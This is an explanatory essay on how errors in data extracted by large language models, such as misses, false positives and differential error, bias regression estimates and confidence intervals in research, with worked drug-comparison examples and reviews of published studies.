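# How Errors in AI-Extracted Data Distort Scientific Findings

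## How a model's output becomes research data

Much of what researchers want to know about people and institutions is recorded in text such as doctors' notes, job advertisements, parliamentary speeches and company filings. Before researchers can count or compare this information, someone has to turn it into variables, the columns of values that statistical software works on. Trained assistants used to do this by hand, and many still do, but since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives a document and a question and returns a value, such as "remote job: yes", called a *model label*. A column of model labels is an *extracted variable*.

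Models get some labels wrong. A researcher who analyzes the labels as if they were all correct is doing a *plug-in analysis*, and the errors carry over into the result. This is tempting because models can save so much time. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, describes a project that cut the reading of about 9,000 patients' charts from nine weeks to ten minutes.

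### From a case note to a published claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether patients on a new drug suffer more adverse events (harmful effects during treatment) than patients on an older one. She has 10,000 case notes, one per patient, with 5,000 for each drug. She uses a model to read each note and record whether it mentions an adverse event.

In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) used an early version of GPT-4 to extract details of adverse events from the notes of 293 patients. The patients had received CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses the patient's own re-engineered immune cells. The hospital held 25,974 notes from the 30 days after treatment, and the team kept 4,762 of them, all progress notes of a suitable length. This selection excluded any event recorded only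 in a nursing note.

The next step is the codebook, which sets out what counts, such as whether to include a mild headache or a rash that began before treatment. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) shows how detailed a codebook has to be, using a rubric that scores how specific a student's study goal is. A goal of preparing "for the tutorial" scores 0, and one that names the day and the five articles to read scores 2. The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt, the instruction that goes to the model with every note.

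The model uses the prompt and the note to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At the settings researchers usually choose for this work, it outputs the most probable one. Fang and colleagues point out that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label. Most pipelines also require a fixed format. The protocol of *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a prostate cancer study, gives the model every variable with its permitted values and requires an explicit null for anything the document does not mention. The software then discards any value whose supporting quotation it cannot find in the source.

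A script writes the answer into a table: patient 4,127, new drug, adverse event 1. When the table is full, the researcher runs a *regression*, a calculation of how one variable changes with another. For a yes/no outcome a common form is

logit P(y = 1) = α + βx

where y is the label, x is 1 for the new drug and 0 for the older one, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the model labels 600 notes in the new-drug group as positive and 500 in the other. Then β is about 0.20, which is the odds version of a plainer fact: 12 percent against 10 percent.

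How far could chance alone have moved that two-point difference? The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary if she drew new samples of the same size. For two proportions it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

which here comes to 0.63 percentage points. A 95 percent *confidence interval* runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so from 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95 percent of samples; the share that actually do is their *coverage*. The result is *statistically significant* at the usual threshold, because a gap this large would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if the drugs did not differ. She publishes: patients on the new drug had more adverse events. The claim is about patients, although what she counted was model labels, and nothing in the formula asks whether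 those labels are right.

### How a cell can be wrong

A model that labels notes "yes" or "no" for an adverse event can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a note that records an event but is labeled "no", and a *false positive* is a note that records no event but is labeled "yes". *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model labels "yes", and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it labels "no". *Precision* is the share of "yes" labels that are correct, and it can be low even when the other two are high. The oncology review cites a comparison with sensitivity near 95 percent, specificity near 94 percent and precision of only about 15 percent. Those figures are consistent if about 1 hospital encounter in 90 involved a true event. Among 10,000 encounters, the model would then find about 105 of 110 events and wrongly flag about 590 other encounters. *A Large Language Model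 Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a chart review of 10,659 patients, where the smallest model had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a precision of 0.4.

Some cells are wrong because the model misread the text. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* traces false positives to illnesses the doctor had listed only as possibilities and to complicated negation, as when a patient denies a family history of heart disease and then mentions a grandfather's heart attack. The error categories in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* include confusing past drug use with current use and attributing someone else's drug use to the patient.

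Other cells contain guesses by the model. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports a test in which researchers silently removed the decisive wording from 238 clinical notes. The model should have declined to answer every time, but it answered on 66. On notes where some indirect phrasing remained, the model answered about as often as before the edit, but its accuracy fell from 85 to 38 percent, barely better than always giving the most common answer.

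Overlooked text is probably the more common problem. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested models from 2024 on extracting data from published studies and found that 91 percent of errors were missing or incorrect values, while a small remainder were fabricated. In the running example, the overlooked text is the single line about a rash on the last page of a long note.

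Some cells are wrong only relative to what the researcher meant. The Portuguese benchmark counts a miss when a note mentions regular use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the model does not record diabetes. Under the *CONTEXT-PCa* protocol, the model must not infer a diagnosis from medication alone. Leaving out diabetes would therefore be an error in the first project and correct in the second. Guillot and colleagues had a similar problem. With a prompt listing 25 known complications, their model found one of them, a neurological syndrome called ICANS, in 102 patients. With a prompt about ICANS alone, it found the syndrome in 132. Part of the gap may come from "grade 0", which clinicians write to record that the syndrome is absent. The second prompt asked for grade 0 entries, and 55 of the 132 patients had one.

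Missing information in the text causes similar problems. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) tested three wordings of one instruction on the same hospital discharge summaries, with "yes", "no" and "not documented" as the permitted values. Most of the disagreement between wordings disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The effect of this disagreement on a study's findings depends on whether the researcher counts the undocumented notes. If 600 notes are labeled "yes", 1,400 "no" and 3,000 "not documented", the adverse event rate is 12 percent with the undocumented notes included and 30 percent without them.

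Finally, the model may refuse, or return something no script can parse. The *labeling rate* is the share of records that get a usable label. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found one paper that discarded texts that triggered a content filter and another that repeated the request until the model returned a number. If notes about overdoses trigger the filter more often than notes about sore throats, discarding them removes adverse events from the data. The pipeline in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) at least logs failed extractions separately from values recorded as "not mentioned".

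### Why the errors are silent

An extracted value can be correctly formatted and still be wrong. Model providers now offer modes that let a model produce only tokens that fit the requested format, as *ExtractBench* (2026) explains, but these modes don't make the content true. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap across 21 models. GPT-5.4 returned correctly formatted output 99 percent of the time, but about 80 percent of the individual values were exactly right. The scoring was strict ("United States" for "American" counted as an error), so the share of values that would mislead a researcher is surely smaller than the remaining 20 percent, but all of those values would pass a format check.

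Asking a model to rate its confidence may not help much. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on qualities such as sentiment and clarity, using identical instructions. The models' rankings of the calls had an average correlation of only 0.52, and pairs of models agreed no better when both reported high confidence. These were inexpensive models from late 2025. Newer models disagreed less, but still substantially.

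The pipeline in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* requires a supporting passage for every non-empty answer, which will stop many invented values. An empty answer needs no passage, so this quotation check doesn't catch events that the model overlooked.

A large sample makes matters worse, because it makes the result look precise. With 1,000 notes instead of 10,000, the same 12 and 10 percent would give an interval from −1.9 to 5.9 points, and the researcher would claim nothing. More notes shrink the sampling error. They leave untouched the error that comes from having picked one prompt and one model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of an estimated average into its sources. In much simplified form,

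Var(estimate) ≈ σ²(notes)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(models)/M

for N notes, V prompt wordings and M models. Most studies have V = 1 and M = 1, so the last two terms stay at full size however large N becomes. The usual standard error contains only the first. In two of Messing's applications it came out 53 to 70 percent too small, and the coverage of the usual intervals fell as the number of records grew. A comparison of two groups is somewhat safer than an average, since a prompt that raised both rates by the same amount would leave the difference alone. And the formula only captures disagreement among prompts and models. If they all make the same mistake, it registers nothing.

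### From wrong cells to wrong conclusions

*Random error* moves labels away from their true values in no consistent direction, while *systematic error* moves them the same way each time, as when a model always overrates severity. Fang and colleagues simulated data in which the true slope between goal specificity and student performance was 0.50. Random error in the specificity scores reduced the estimated slope to 0.29, an effect called *attenuation*, in which estimates shrink toward zero. A systematic error of one extra point on every score barely changed the slope, to 0.49, but made the scores themselves uninterpretable.

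So systematic error is not always more harmful to a comparison than random error. In the running case, the harm depends on whether the model's error rates differ between the two drugs. The error is *nondifferential* if the model misses the same share of true events in both groups and raises false alarms at the same rate in both. But if doctors write longer notes about patients on the new drug, and the model overlooks more in long notes, it will miss a larger share of the new drug's events, and the error is *differential*.

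Either kind can lead to four wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) defines them by running the same regression on trusted labels and on model labels. In a Type I error, or false positive, the researcher reports a difference between the drugs where the trusted labels show no significant one. In a Type II error, she misses a difference that the trusted labels do show. In a Type S (sign) error, she finds a significant difference in the wrong direction and declares the safer drug more dangerous. In a Type M (magnitude) error, she gets the direction right but the size wrong, such as two extra adverse events per hundred patients instead of six.

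### How common the practice is

In the best recent count for social science, Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers that eight leading journals published between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27, just over 1 percent, in which researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 tasks. None of the 27 dates from 2022. Leading journals publish slowly, so the figure probably understates current use. Researchers most often used the model's labels in their main analysis. For 29 of the 50 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. For 8 tasks, researchers reported no validation, and for some others they checked very little of the data, in one case 50 of 68,000 posts.

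Other fields are adopting this method too. Boustanifar and Mansouri cite more than a dozen finance and economics papers that use it to turn filings, news articles or earnings calls into variables. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* covers 26 studies that looked for adverse drug events in clinical notes.

Baumann and colleagues searched five databases up to March 2025 and reviewed 93 papers that test language models on social science labeling or give guidance on it. Of these, 8 advise against using models as annotators and 85 recommend it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 disregard validation. Only four of the 93 mention that labeling errors could produce false conclusions in a later statistical analysis. Because these are benchmark and guidance papers, the review covers the advice researchers received, not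 what they did. That may be one reason its results look worse than the count from the leading journals, where referees can ask for a check.

Researchers who accept that models mislabel some records disagree about how to use the labels. Some would analyze the labels as they are if they are accurate enough. Others would have people label a random sample of the records (a *validation sample*) and use the errors found there to correct the estimate. A third group, especially when the true labels can't be checked, would include the labeling errors in the statistical model and estimate them along with its other parameters. The most cautious would base their conclusions only on human labels.

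## What labeling errors do to an estimate

Researchers who disagree about how to use model labels mostly agree on the math of how labeling errors affect an estimate, and much of that math is decades old. In 1954 the statistician Irwin Bross considered a large mental health survey in which psychiatrists could not examine everyone. The survey team would instead score each person on a questionnaire and count everyone past a cutoff as a case, which would miss some real cases and wrongly include some healthy people. Using a language model to label case notes creates the same problem on a larger scale.

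### A single share

The simplest estimate is a share, such as the proportion of patients who had an adverse event. Call the true share p, the model's sensitivity Se and its specificity Sp. Some of the notes labeled "yes" record a real event, and the rest are false positives, so

observed share = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

If 30 of every 100 notes record an event, a model with Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95 finds 24 of them and wrongly flags 3.5 of the other 70, so the observed share is 27.5 percent. If 20 of every 100 notes record the event, the model finds 16 and wrongly flags 4. The observed share is then correct at 20 percent, even though 8 of every 100 labels are wrong, because the 4 false positives cancel the 4 misses. When an event is rare, false positives far outnumber misses because nearly all the notes lack the event. If the true share is 2 percent, the observed share is 6.5 percent.

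Solving the equation for p gives

p = (observed share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. The test was positive for 5.3 percent. Correcting for its sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

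The formula fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the model then flags cases and non-cases at the same rate and its labels contain no information about p. The formula can also give impossible answers. If Sp were 0.95, false positives alone would make the observed share about 5 percent, so an observed share of 3 percent produces a negative p. The researcher should then conclude that her error rates are wrong for these data.

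### An extracted outcome

Most studies compare shares. Return to the two drugs, with 5,000 notes for each, and suppose that the true adverse event rate is 20 percent on the older drug and 30 percent on the new one. If the error is nondifferential, so that Se and Sp are the same in both groups, subtracting one observed share from the other leaves

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

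With the values above, the factor is 0.75, so the 10-point gap appears as 7.5 points. The researcher underestimates the gap but still correctly identifies which drug causes more events.

Now suppose the error is differential because the new drug's notes are longer, with a sensitivity of 0.80 for the older drug and 0.50 for the new one.

| | Older drug | New drug | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
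| True rate | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Observed, sensitivity 0.80 in both groups | 20% | 27.5% | +7.5 |
| Observed, sensitivity 0.80 and 0.50 | 20% | 18.5% | −1.5 |

The more dangerous drug now looks slightly safer. Overall accuracy is still about 87 percent, down from about 91 percent when both groups had the higher sensitivity, a drop that might not worry someone looking only at accuracy. With 5,000 notes per group, the 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero, so the researcher would probably report no clear difference. With 50,000 per group, the interval runs from −2.0 to −1.0, and the estimate is six standard errors from zero in the wrong direction.

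Differences in specificity can distort a comparison even more when the event is rare. Suppose that 2 percent of patients have an event on either drug. If sensitivity differs between the groups by three points, the observed rates differ by only 0.06 points, because there are so few events to miss. If specificity differs by three points, say 0.95 against 0.92, the observed rates differ by 2.9 points even though the true rates are equal. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of medical screening, attributes most of the bias in such comparisons to false positives, particularly to the difference in false-positive rates between the groups.

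If the model makes no false positives and misses the same share of events in both groups, the difference between the groups' rates shrinks but their ratio stays the same. For example, if the model misses 20 percent of events, rates of 20 percent for the older drug and 30 percent for the new one become 16 and 24 percent. The difference falls from 10 points to 8, but the new drug's rate is still one and a half times the older drug's. False positives do distort the ratio. With Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95, true rates of 1 and 2 percent become 5.75 and 6.5 percent, so a doubling of risk looks like a 13 percent increase.

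Some of this may surprise economists, many of whom learned that error in an outcome is harmless. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) explains when that lesson applies. If the outcome is continuous, like blood pressure, and the error is unrelated to everything else in the regression, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. That condition on the error is one version of the "classical" error assumption. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) gives a version in which errors in a variable are unrelated to its true value, to the true values of the other variables and to the errors in measuring those.

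A yes/no label can't meet that condition. Its error can only be downward when the true value is "yes" and upward when it is "no", so the error always depends on the true value. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* concludes that even a linear regression is therefore biased when only its yes/no outcome contains errors. Researchers often run logistic regressions on such outcomes, and Hausman reports simulations of these in which misclassifying as little as 2 percent of records caused significant bias, even in large samples.

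### An extracted explanatory variable

A researcher may also use an extracted variable to explain another variable. Suppose she wants to know how much longer patients with an adverse event stay in hospital. The hospital's records give every length of stay exactly, and the model supplies only the "yes" or "no" for the event. She compares the average stay of the patients the model flagged with the average stay of the rest.

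Both groups are mixtures. The flagged group contains some patients without an event, and the unflagged group contains some with one. If the errors have nothing to do with length of stay,

observed difference = [P(event | flagged) − P(event | unflagged)] × true difference

The result goes back to *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (Aigner, 1973). The first probability is the model's precision, so precision matters directly here.

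Suppose 10 percent of patients had an event, and the model again has Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 80 of the 100 with an event and 45 of the 900 without, so 93.5 percent of its labels are correct. Of the 125 flagged patients, 64 percent had an event, compared with 2.3 percent of the 875 unflagged. The slope is therefore multiplied by 0.64 − 0.023, or about 0.62, which shrinks it by 38 percent. If patients with an event stay five days longer, the estimate will be 3.1 days.

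The loss depends heavily on how common the event is, even when the model's error rates stay the same:

| Share of patients with an event | Accuracy | Share of the true difference that remains | A five-day difference reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 77% | 3.8 days |
| 10% | 93.5% | 62% | 3.1 days |
| 1% | 94.9% | 14% | 0.7 days |

Accuracy improves from row to row while the estimate gets worse. At 1 percent, most of the flagged patients had no event at all.

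All of this assumes that the patients the model gets wrong stay about as long as the similar patients it gets right. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, calls errors *selective* when that is not so and works out what they add. Write τ for the true difference, FDR for the share of flagged patients without an event, and FOR for the share of unflagged patients with one. Then

observed difference = (1 − FDR − FOR)·τ + κ₁Δ₁ + κ₀Δ₀

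The first term is Aigner's result in other symbols. Δ₁ is the average stay of the patients whose events the model caught minus that of the patients whose events it missed. Δ₀ is the average stay of the false positives minus that of the patients it correctly left unflagged. The weights are

κ₁ = (1 − FDR)(1 − Se) + FOR·Se

κ₀ = FDR·Sp + (1 − FOR)(1 − Sp)

which come to about 0.15 and 0.39 in the 10 percent example.

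Selective errors are plausible here because patients who stay longer have longer notes. If the model misses events in long notes, so that the patients it misses stay ten days longer than those it catches, she would estimate the five-day difference as 1.6 days. If long notes instead give the model more chances to flag an event that didn't happen, and the patients it wrongly flags stay ten days longer than other patients without an event, she would estimate 7.0 days. In the second case, she would find a difference of 3.9 days even if adverse events had no connection with length of stay. Farahat found that a language model labeling real job advertisements tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs.

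### The general rule

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) give a rule that covers both kinds of variable and any number of covariates (the other variables in a regression). They trace it to 1994 work by Bound and co-authors. Let V be the true value, V̂ the model label and Δ = V̂ − V the error, which is −1 for a miss, +1 for a false positive and 0 for a correct label.

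When V is the outcome, the derivation takes one step. An ordinary least squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcome values, with weights that depend only on the covariates. Since V̂ = V + Δ, the coefficients from regressing V̂ on the covariates must equal those from regressing V plus those from regressing Δ:

β = β* + λ

β* is the estimate the researcher would get with the true values, and β is the estimate she gets with model labels. The bias, β − β*, equals λ, the set of coefficients from regressing the error on the covariates.

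In the two-drug example, the model adds 4 false positives per 100 notes for the older drug and misses 4 events, so the average error is zero. For the new drug, with a sensitivity of 0.50, it adds 3.5 false positives and misses 15 events, for an average error of −11.5 points. Regressing the error on the drug therefore gives −11.5, which turns the true difference of 10 points into an estimate of −1.5. If the sensitivity is 0.80 for both drugs, the new drug's average error is 3.5 − 6 = −2.5 points, and the estimate is 7.5. Even nondifferential error is related to the drug, because the drug that causes more events leaves more for the model to miss.

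When V is the explanatory variable, write the true regression as W = α*V + ν, where W is the outcome and ν is whatever V leaves unexplained. Regressing W on the label V̂ instead gives

α = λ₁α* + λ₂

where λ₁ is the slope from regressing the true value on the label, and λ₂ is the slope from regressing ν on the label. For a yes/no variable, λ₁ is Aigner's difference between two probabilities. The second slope is zero if the label is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome, and selective errors make it something other than zero.

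Accuracy limits the distortion, although it appears in neither formula. Ludwig and colleagues prove that if every label lies within some small distance of the truth, the distortion can't exceed a fixed multiple of that distance. In a comparison of two groups, labeling errors can change the gap by at most the sum of the two groups' error rates. Labels that are 98 percent accurate in each group can therefore shift the gap by up to 4 points. That hardly matters if the true gap is 20 points, but it could reverse a gap of 2. Within that limit, the distortion depends on which records the model gets wrong. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that only labels that match the trusted measurement everywhere are safe for every possible analysis, a standard no current model meets.

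Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, illustrate the point with a simulated study of a new antibiotic. They generated 10,000 patients from a known model,

logit P(Y = 1) = −1 + X₁ + X₂

where Y is an adverse event, X₁ is 1 for the new drug, and X₂ is a control variable. The true effect of the drug is therefore 1.0. They then had three imaginary annotators label the outcome. The first flips 15 percent of labels at random. The second makes only misses, overlooking 25 percent of events among patients on the new drug but 1 percent among the others. The third also makes only misses, and overlooks 3 percent on the new drug and 30 percent among the others.

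| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| More misses on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| More misses on the comparison drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

As odds ratios, the true effect is about 2.7 and the estimates are 1.9, 1.4 and 4.2. On this scale, the two accurate annotators both give estimates further from the truth than the inaccurate one does. Their accuracy differs by only two tenths of a percentage point, yet one estimate is far too low and the other far too high. Yang and Wang chose these error patterns to make a point, and a 25-fold difference in miss rates is extreme. The simulation shows that distortions this large can happen at 94 percent accuracy, but not how often they do.

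### The right width in the wrong place

The usual confidence interval generally isn't wide enough to allow for labeling error. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows this for regressions with an extracted explanatory variable, in a setting where labeling error and sampling error are of similar size. The estimate varies from sample to sample about as much as it would with the true values, and the usual standard error measures that variation correctly. But the estimates cluster around the wrong number, so the interval is centered in the wrong place.

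The same thing happens in the two-drug comparison. With Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95 in both groups and 5,000 notes for each drug, the standard error of the observed gap is 0.85 points. With the true labels it would be 0.86. The interval is almost exactly as wide as it should be, but its center is on average 7.5 when the truth is 10. Larger samples make this worse:

| Notes per drug | Typical 95% interval (points) | Coverage of the true gap of 10 |
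|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 to 12.8 | about 85% |
| 5,000 | 5.8 to 9.2 | about 16% |
| 50,000 | 7.0 to 8.0 | practically 0% |

With 500 notes, the confidence interval is wide enough that it usually includes the true value despite the bias. Each tenfold increase in the sample size cuts the standard error by about two thirds but leaves the bias at 2.5 points.

Even a low rate of labeling errors can make confidence intervals misleading when the sample is large. Battaglia and colleagues simulated 25,000 records with a true slope of 2 and wrong labels on only 1.2 percent of the records. By Aigner's formula, the average estimate should be about 1.95, an error few researchers would care about. But the standard error is only about 0.014, so the estimate is typically about three and a half standard errors from the true slope. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true slope about 5 percent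 of the time.

Battaglia and colleagues gauge the danger by multiplying √n, where n is the number of records, by the share of all records that are false positives. If the dataset grows a hundredfold, the model has to make a tenth as many of these errors per record to keep that number constant, which is usually much harder than collecting more text.

Battaglia and colleagues argue that worries about standard errors are therefore misplaced, which seems to conflict with Messing's finding that the usual standard error is far too small. Both results describe the same displacement of the estimate. Messing considers all the prompts and models a researcher might have chosen, and the displacement counts as variance because it varies across those choices. Once the researcher has chosen a prompt and a model, the displacement is a fixed shift.

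Labeling error makes a true difference harder to detect, but a larger sample can restore the lost statistical power. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, note that restoring it may take 50 times as many records or more when the measurement is poor. They list the idea that large numbers compensate for measurement error as the first of five myths in epidemiology, because the bias remains whatever the sample size.

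### When error weakens a finding, and when it doesn't

Many researchers believe that measurement error can only weaken a finding. If so, a significant result from imperfect labels would be more convincing, because the true effect would be even larger. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968) gave the classic statement of this view in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*. They wrote that misclassification never makes a difference look larger than it is, and they found "some comfort" in this. Decades later, *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* argued on the same grounds that studies with misclassified exposures tend to miss real effects.

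The belief that labeling errors only weaken a finding is correct under some conditions. If the error is nondifferential and the true difference is zero, the observed difference is on average (Se + Sp − 1) × 0, or zero, so the labels create no false findings beyond those expected by chance. If there is a true difference, the observed difference is smaller on average but has the same sign, as long as Se + Sp exceeds 1. Gullen and colleagues showed that this also holds when both the outcome and the grouping variable contain errors, if the two sets of errors are independent. The shrinkage then compounds. With two equal groups and every error rate at 10 percent, errors in one variable leave 80 percent of the difference, and errors in both leave 64 percent.

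Gullen and colleagues stated their assumptions and warned that there might be no "nice" relationship if the errors in the two variables were connected. Later users often relied on the reassuring result without its conditions. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, complained that many investigators write as if nondifferential error always weakens an association.

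The error rates have to be the same in both groups, because even a slight difference can push an estimate away from zero. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples. In the drug study, suppose the true rates are 20 percent for the older drug and 21 percent for the new one. Specificity is 0.95 for both drugs, but sensitivity is 0.80 for the older drug and 0.85 for the new one. The one-point gap would then be measured as 1.8 points. If both true rates were 20 percent, these error rates would produce a gap of one point, which with 50,000 notes per drug would be about four standard errors from zero. Detecting a five-point difference in sensitivity would require a validation sample with many true events.

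The belief also concerns the average over many studies, and a researcher usually has only one. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, simulated 500 studies of 5,000 people in which an exposure doubled the risk of disease. When the measure missed 5 percent of exposed people and had no false positives, the average estimate was slightly too low, but in 46 percent of the studies the misclassified data gave a larger estimate than the correct data would have. Most of these overestimates were small. When the measure also labeled 5 percent of unexposed people as exposed, the share of studies with overestimates fell to 3 percent. Overestimates are therefore most common where the average bias is too small to matter much, and I would not argue against the belief on this evidence alone.

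Errors in a control variable are a more serious exception. Suppose the new drug has no effect on adverse events, but doctors give it to sicker patients. Of those on the new drug, 60 percent are severely ill, against 20 percent on the older one. Severely ill patients have an event 40 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, so the crude rates are 28 percent for the new drug and 16 percent for the older one. Comparing patients of equal severity would remove the gap. Now suppose a model extracts severity from the notes with Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95 for both drugs, so its errors are nondifferential. A gap of 4.8 points remains among the patients it labels severe and 5.7 points among the rest, so the new drug still appears to cause events after the adjustment.

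This kind of error has mattered in politics. Brunner and Austin (2009) discuss early evaluations of Head Start, the American preschool program. The evaluations suggested that children in its summer-only version did worse on a test than children who had not attended, even after controlling for socioeconomic status. If a study measures socioeconomic status poorly, controlling for it leaves part of the children's disadvantage in the comparison, and that part looks like harm done by the program.

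The rule can also fail for variables with more than two categories, as van Smeden and colleagues point out. Suppose equal numbers of patients take a low and a high dose, and the event rates are 10 percent on no drug, 10 percent on the low dose and 40 percent on the high dose. If the model labels a fifth of the high-dose patients as low-dose, the group labeled low-dose will have an event rate of 15 percent, and the low dose will appear harmful even though it isn't.

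Labeling errors usually shrink a slope, but they can inflate it when researchers average the labels within groups. Suppose a researcher tests whether hospitals with a higher share of notes recording an adverse event also have longer average stays. If sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95 at every hospital, the differences between the hospitals' shares shrink to 75 percent of their true size, while the average stays do not change. The estimated slope is therefore a third too large. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains this effect for studies that compare regions or other groups. If each hospital's share is based on only a few notes, sampling noise reduces the slope.

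The exception most specific to language models arises when one model extracts two variables from the same document. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, which still describes nondifferential error as usually weakening an estimate, makes an exception for exposures and outcomes that people report on the same questionnaire. Using one model to extract both variables from a case note is similar. Suppose half the patients took a drug, and 20 percent had an adverse event whether or not they took it. The model reads 90 percent of the notes perfectly, but the other 10 percent are badly scanned, and for those it answers "no" to both questions. Its sensitivity for adverse events is 0.90 whether or not the patient took the drug, so the error is nondifferential. Yet all the badly scanned notes end up in the "no drug" group with no events recorded. The observed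 event rate is therefore 20 percent among patients labeled as taking the drug and 16.4 percent among the rest, a difference of 3.6 points caused entirely by extraction errors.

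## The case for using accurate model labels as they are

Some researchers think these distortions rarely matter if a model labels records about as well as a person does. Social scientists have long run regressions on hand-coded variables, usually reporting how often their coders agreed but not correcting for the coders' errors. These researchers argue that a model's labels can be used the same way if they are no less accurate.

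Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) helped make this view popular with an early study. They compared ChatGPT with workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and concluded that the model "may already be a superior approach". Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, suspected that many such studies overstated the models' performance by using public datasets that might have been in their training data. They tested GPT-4 on 27 labeling tasks from 11 datasets that were not openly available, most of them in password-protected archives. Its median accuracy was 85 percent, but on nine of the tasks it missed more than half the true cases, or more than half of its "yes" labels were wrong, or both. Accuracy could be high despite these errors because in the median task only about a quarter of the texts had the property, so answering "no" every time would have been right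 about 75 percent of the time.

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) give the fullest recent defense of using accurate model labels as they are in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*. They argue that the labels are usable as data if they are *accurate*, meaning that they agree with trusted labels, and *direct*, meaning that the model gets them from the text rather than from memory or guesswork. The paper accompanies GABRIEL, a free software package that asks OpenAI's GPT models the same question about every document in a collection. OpenAI funded the research. Asirvatham works there, and Mokski did during the research.

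### More than a thousand tasks

Asirvatham and colleagues started from about 317,000 text datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. They kept those with human labels and open licenses, then used GPT to screen out unsuitable ones, which left 338. These supplied 1,141 yes/no tasks of up to 200 texts each, such as whether a news article is about sports or whether a speech opposes immigration. This procedure makes it hard to pick only tasks that suit the model.

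| Model | Median agreement with human labels | Range for the middle half of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 52.5–78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 68.0–90.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.5% | 68.9–91.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.0% | 70.0–93.5% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 71.4–94.5% |

The table supports the argument that models improve quickly. GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest of its generation, did slightly better than GPT-4o. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models probably do even better.

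A careful researcher may also get higher agreement than these figures show. GPT-5 wrote many of the task definitions by inferring what the original annotators had been asked, whereas a researcher would supply her own codebook. Some of the disagreements must also be the annotators' mistakes. But agreement in the worst tenth of tasks was around 50 percent or lower, no better than a coin toss on a yes/no question. A researcher with only one task can't tell from the median where hers falls. The model's rating of the task's difficulty may give her some warning. Asirvatham and colleagues report in slides from May 2026 that tasks GPT rated as harder had lower accuracy.

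### People as the yardstick

An 85 percent agreement rate between a model and people would be excellent if people agreed with each other 80 percent of the time, but poor if they agreed 99 percent of the time. People often disagree a lot. For example, five people rated the politeness of one short online comment from 12.5 to 71 on a 100-point scale.

To allow for this, Asirvatham and colleagues took 23 variables that several people had rated and correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other people's, and GPT-5's ratings with the average of all the people's. GPT-5 matched the consensus better than a typical person on 13 variables and worse on 3, with no significant difference on the other 7. Its correlation was higher than a typical person's for politeness (0.52 against 0.45) and lower for the formality of sentences (0.75 against 0.83).

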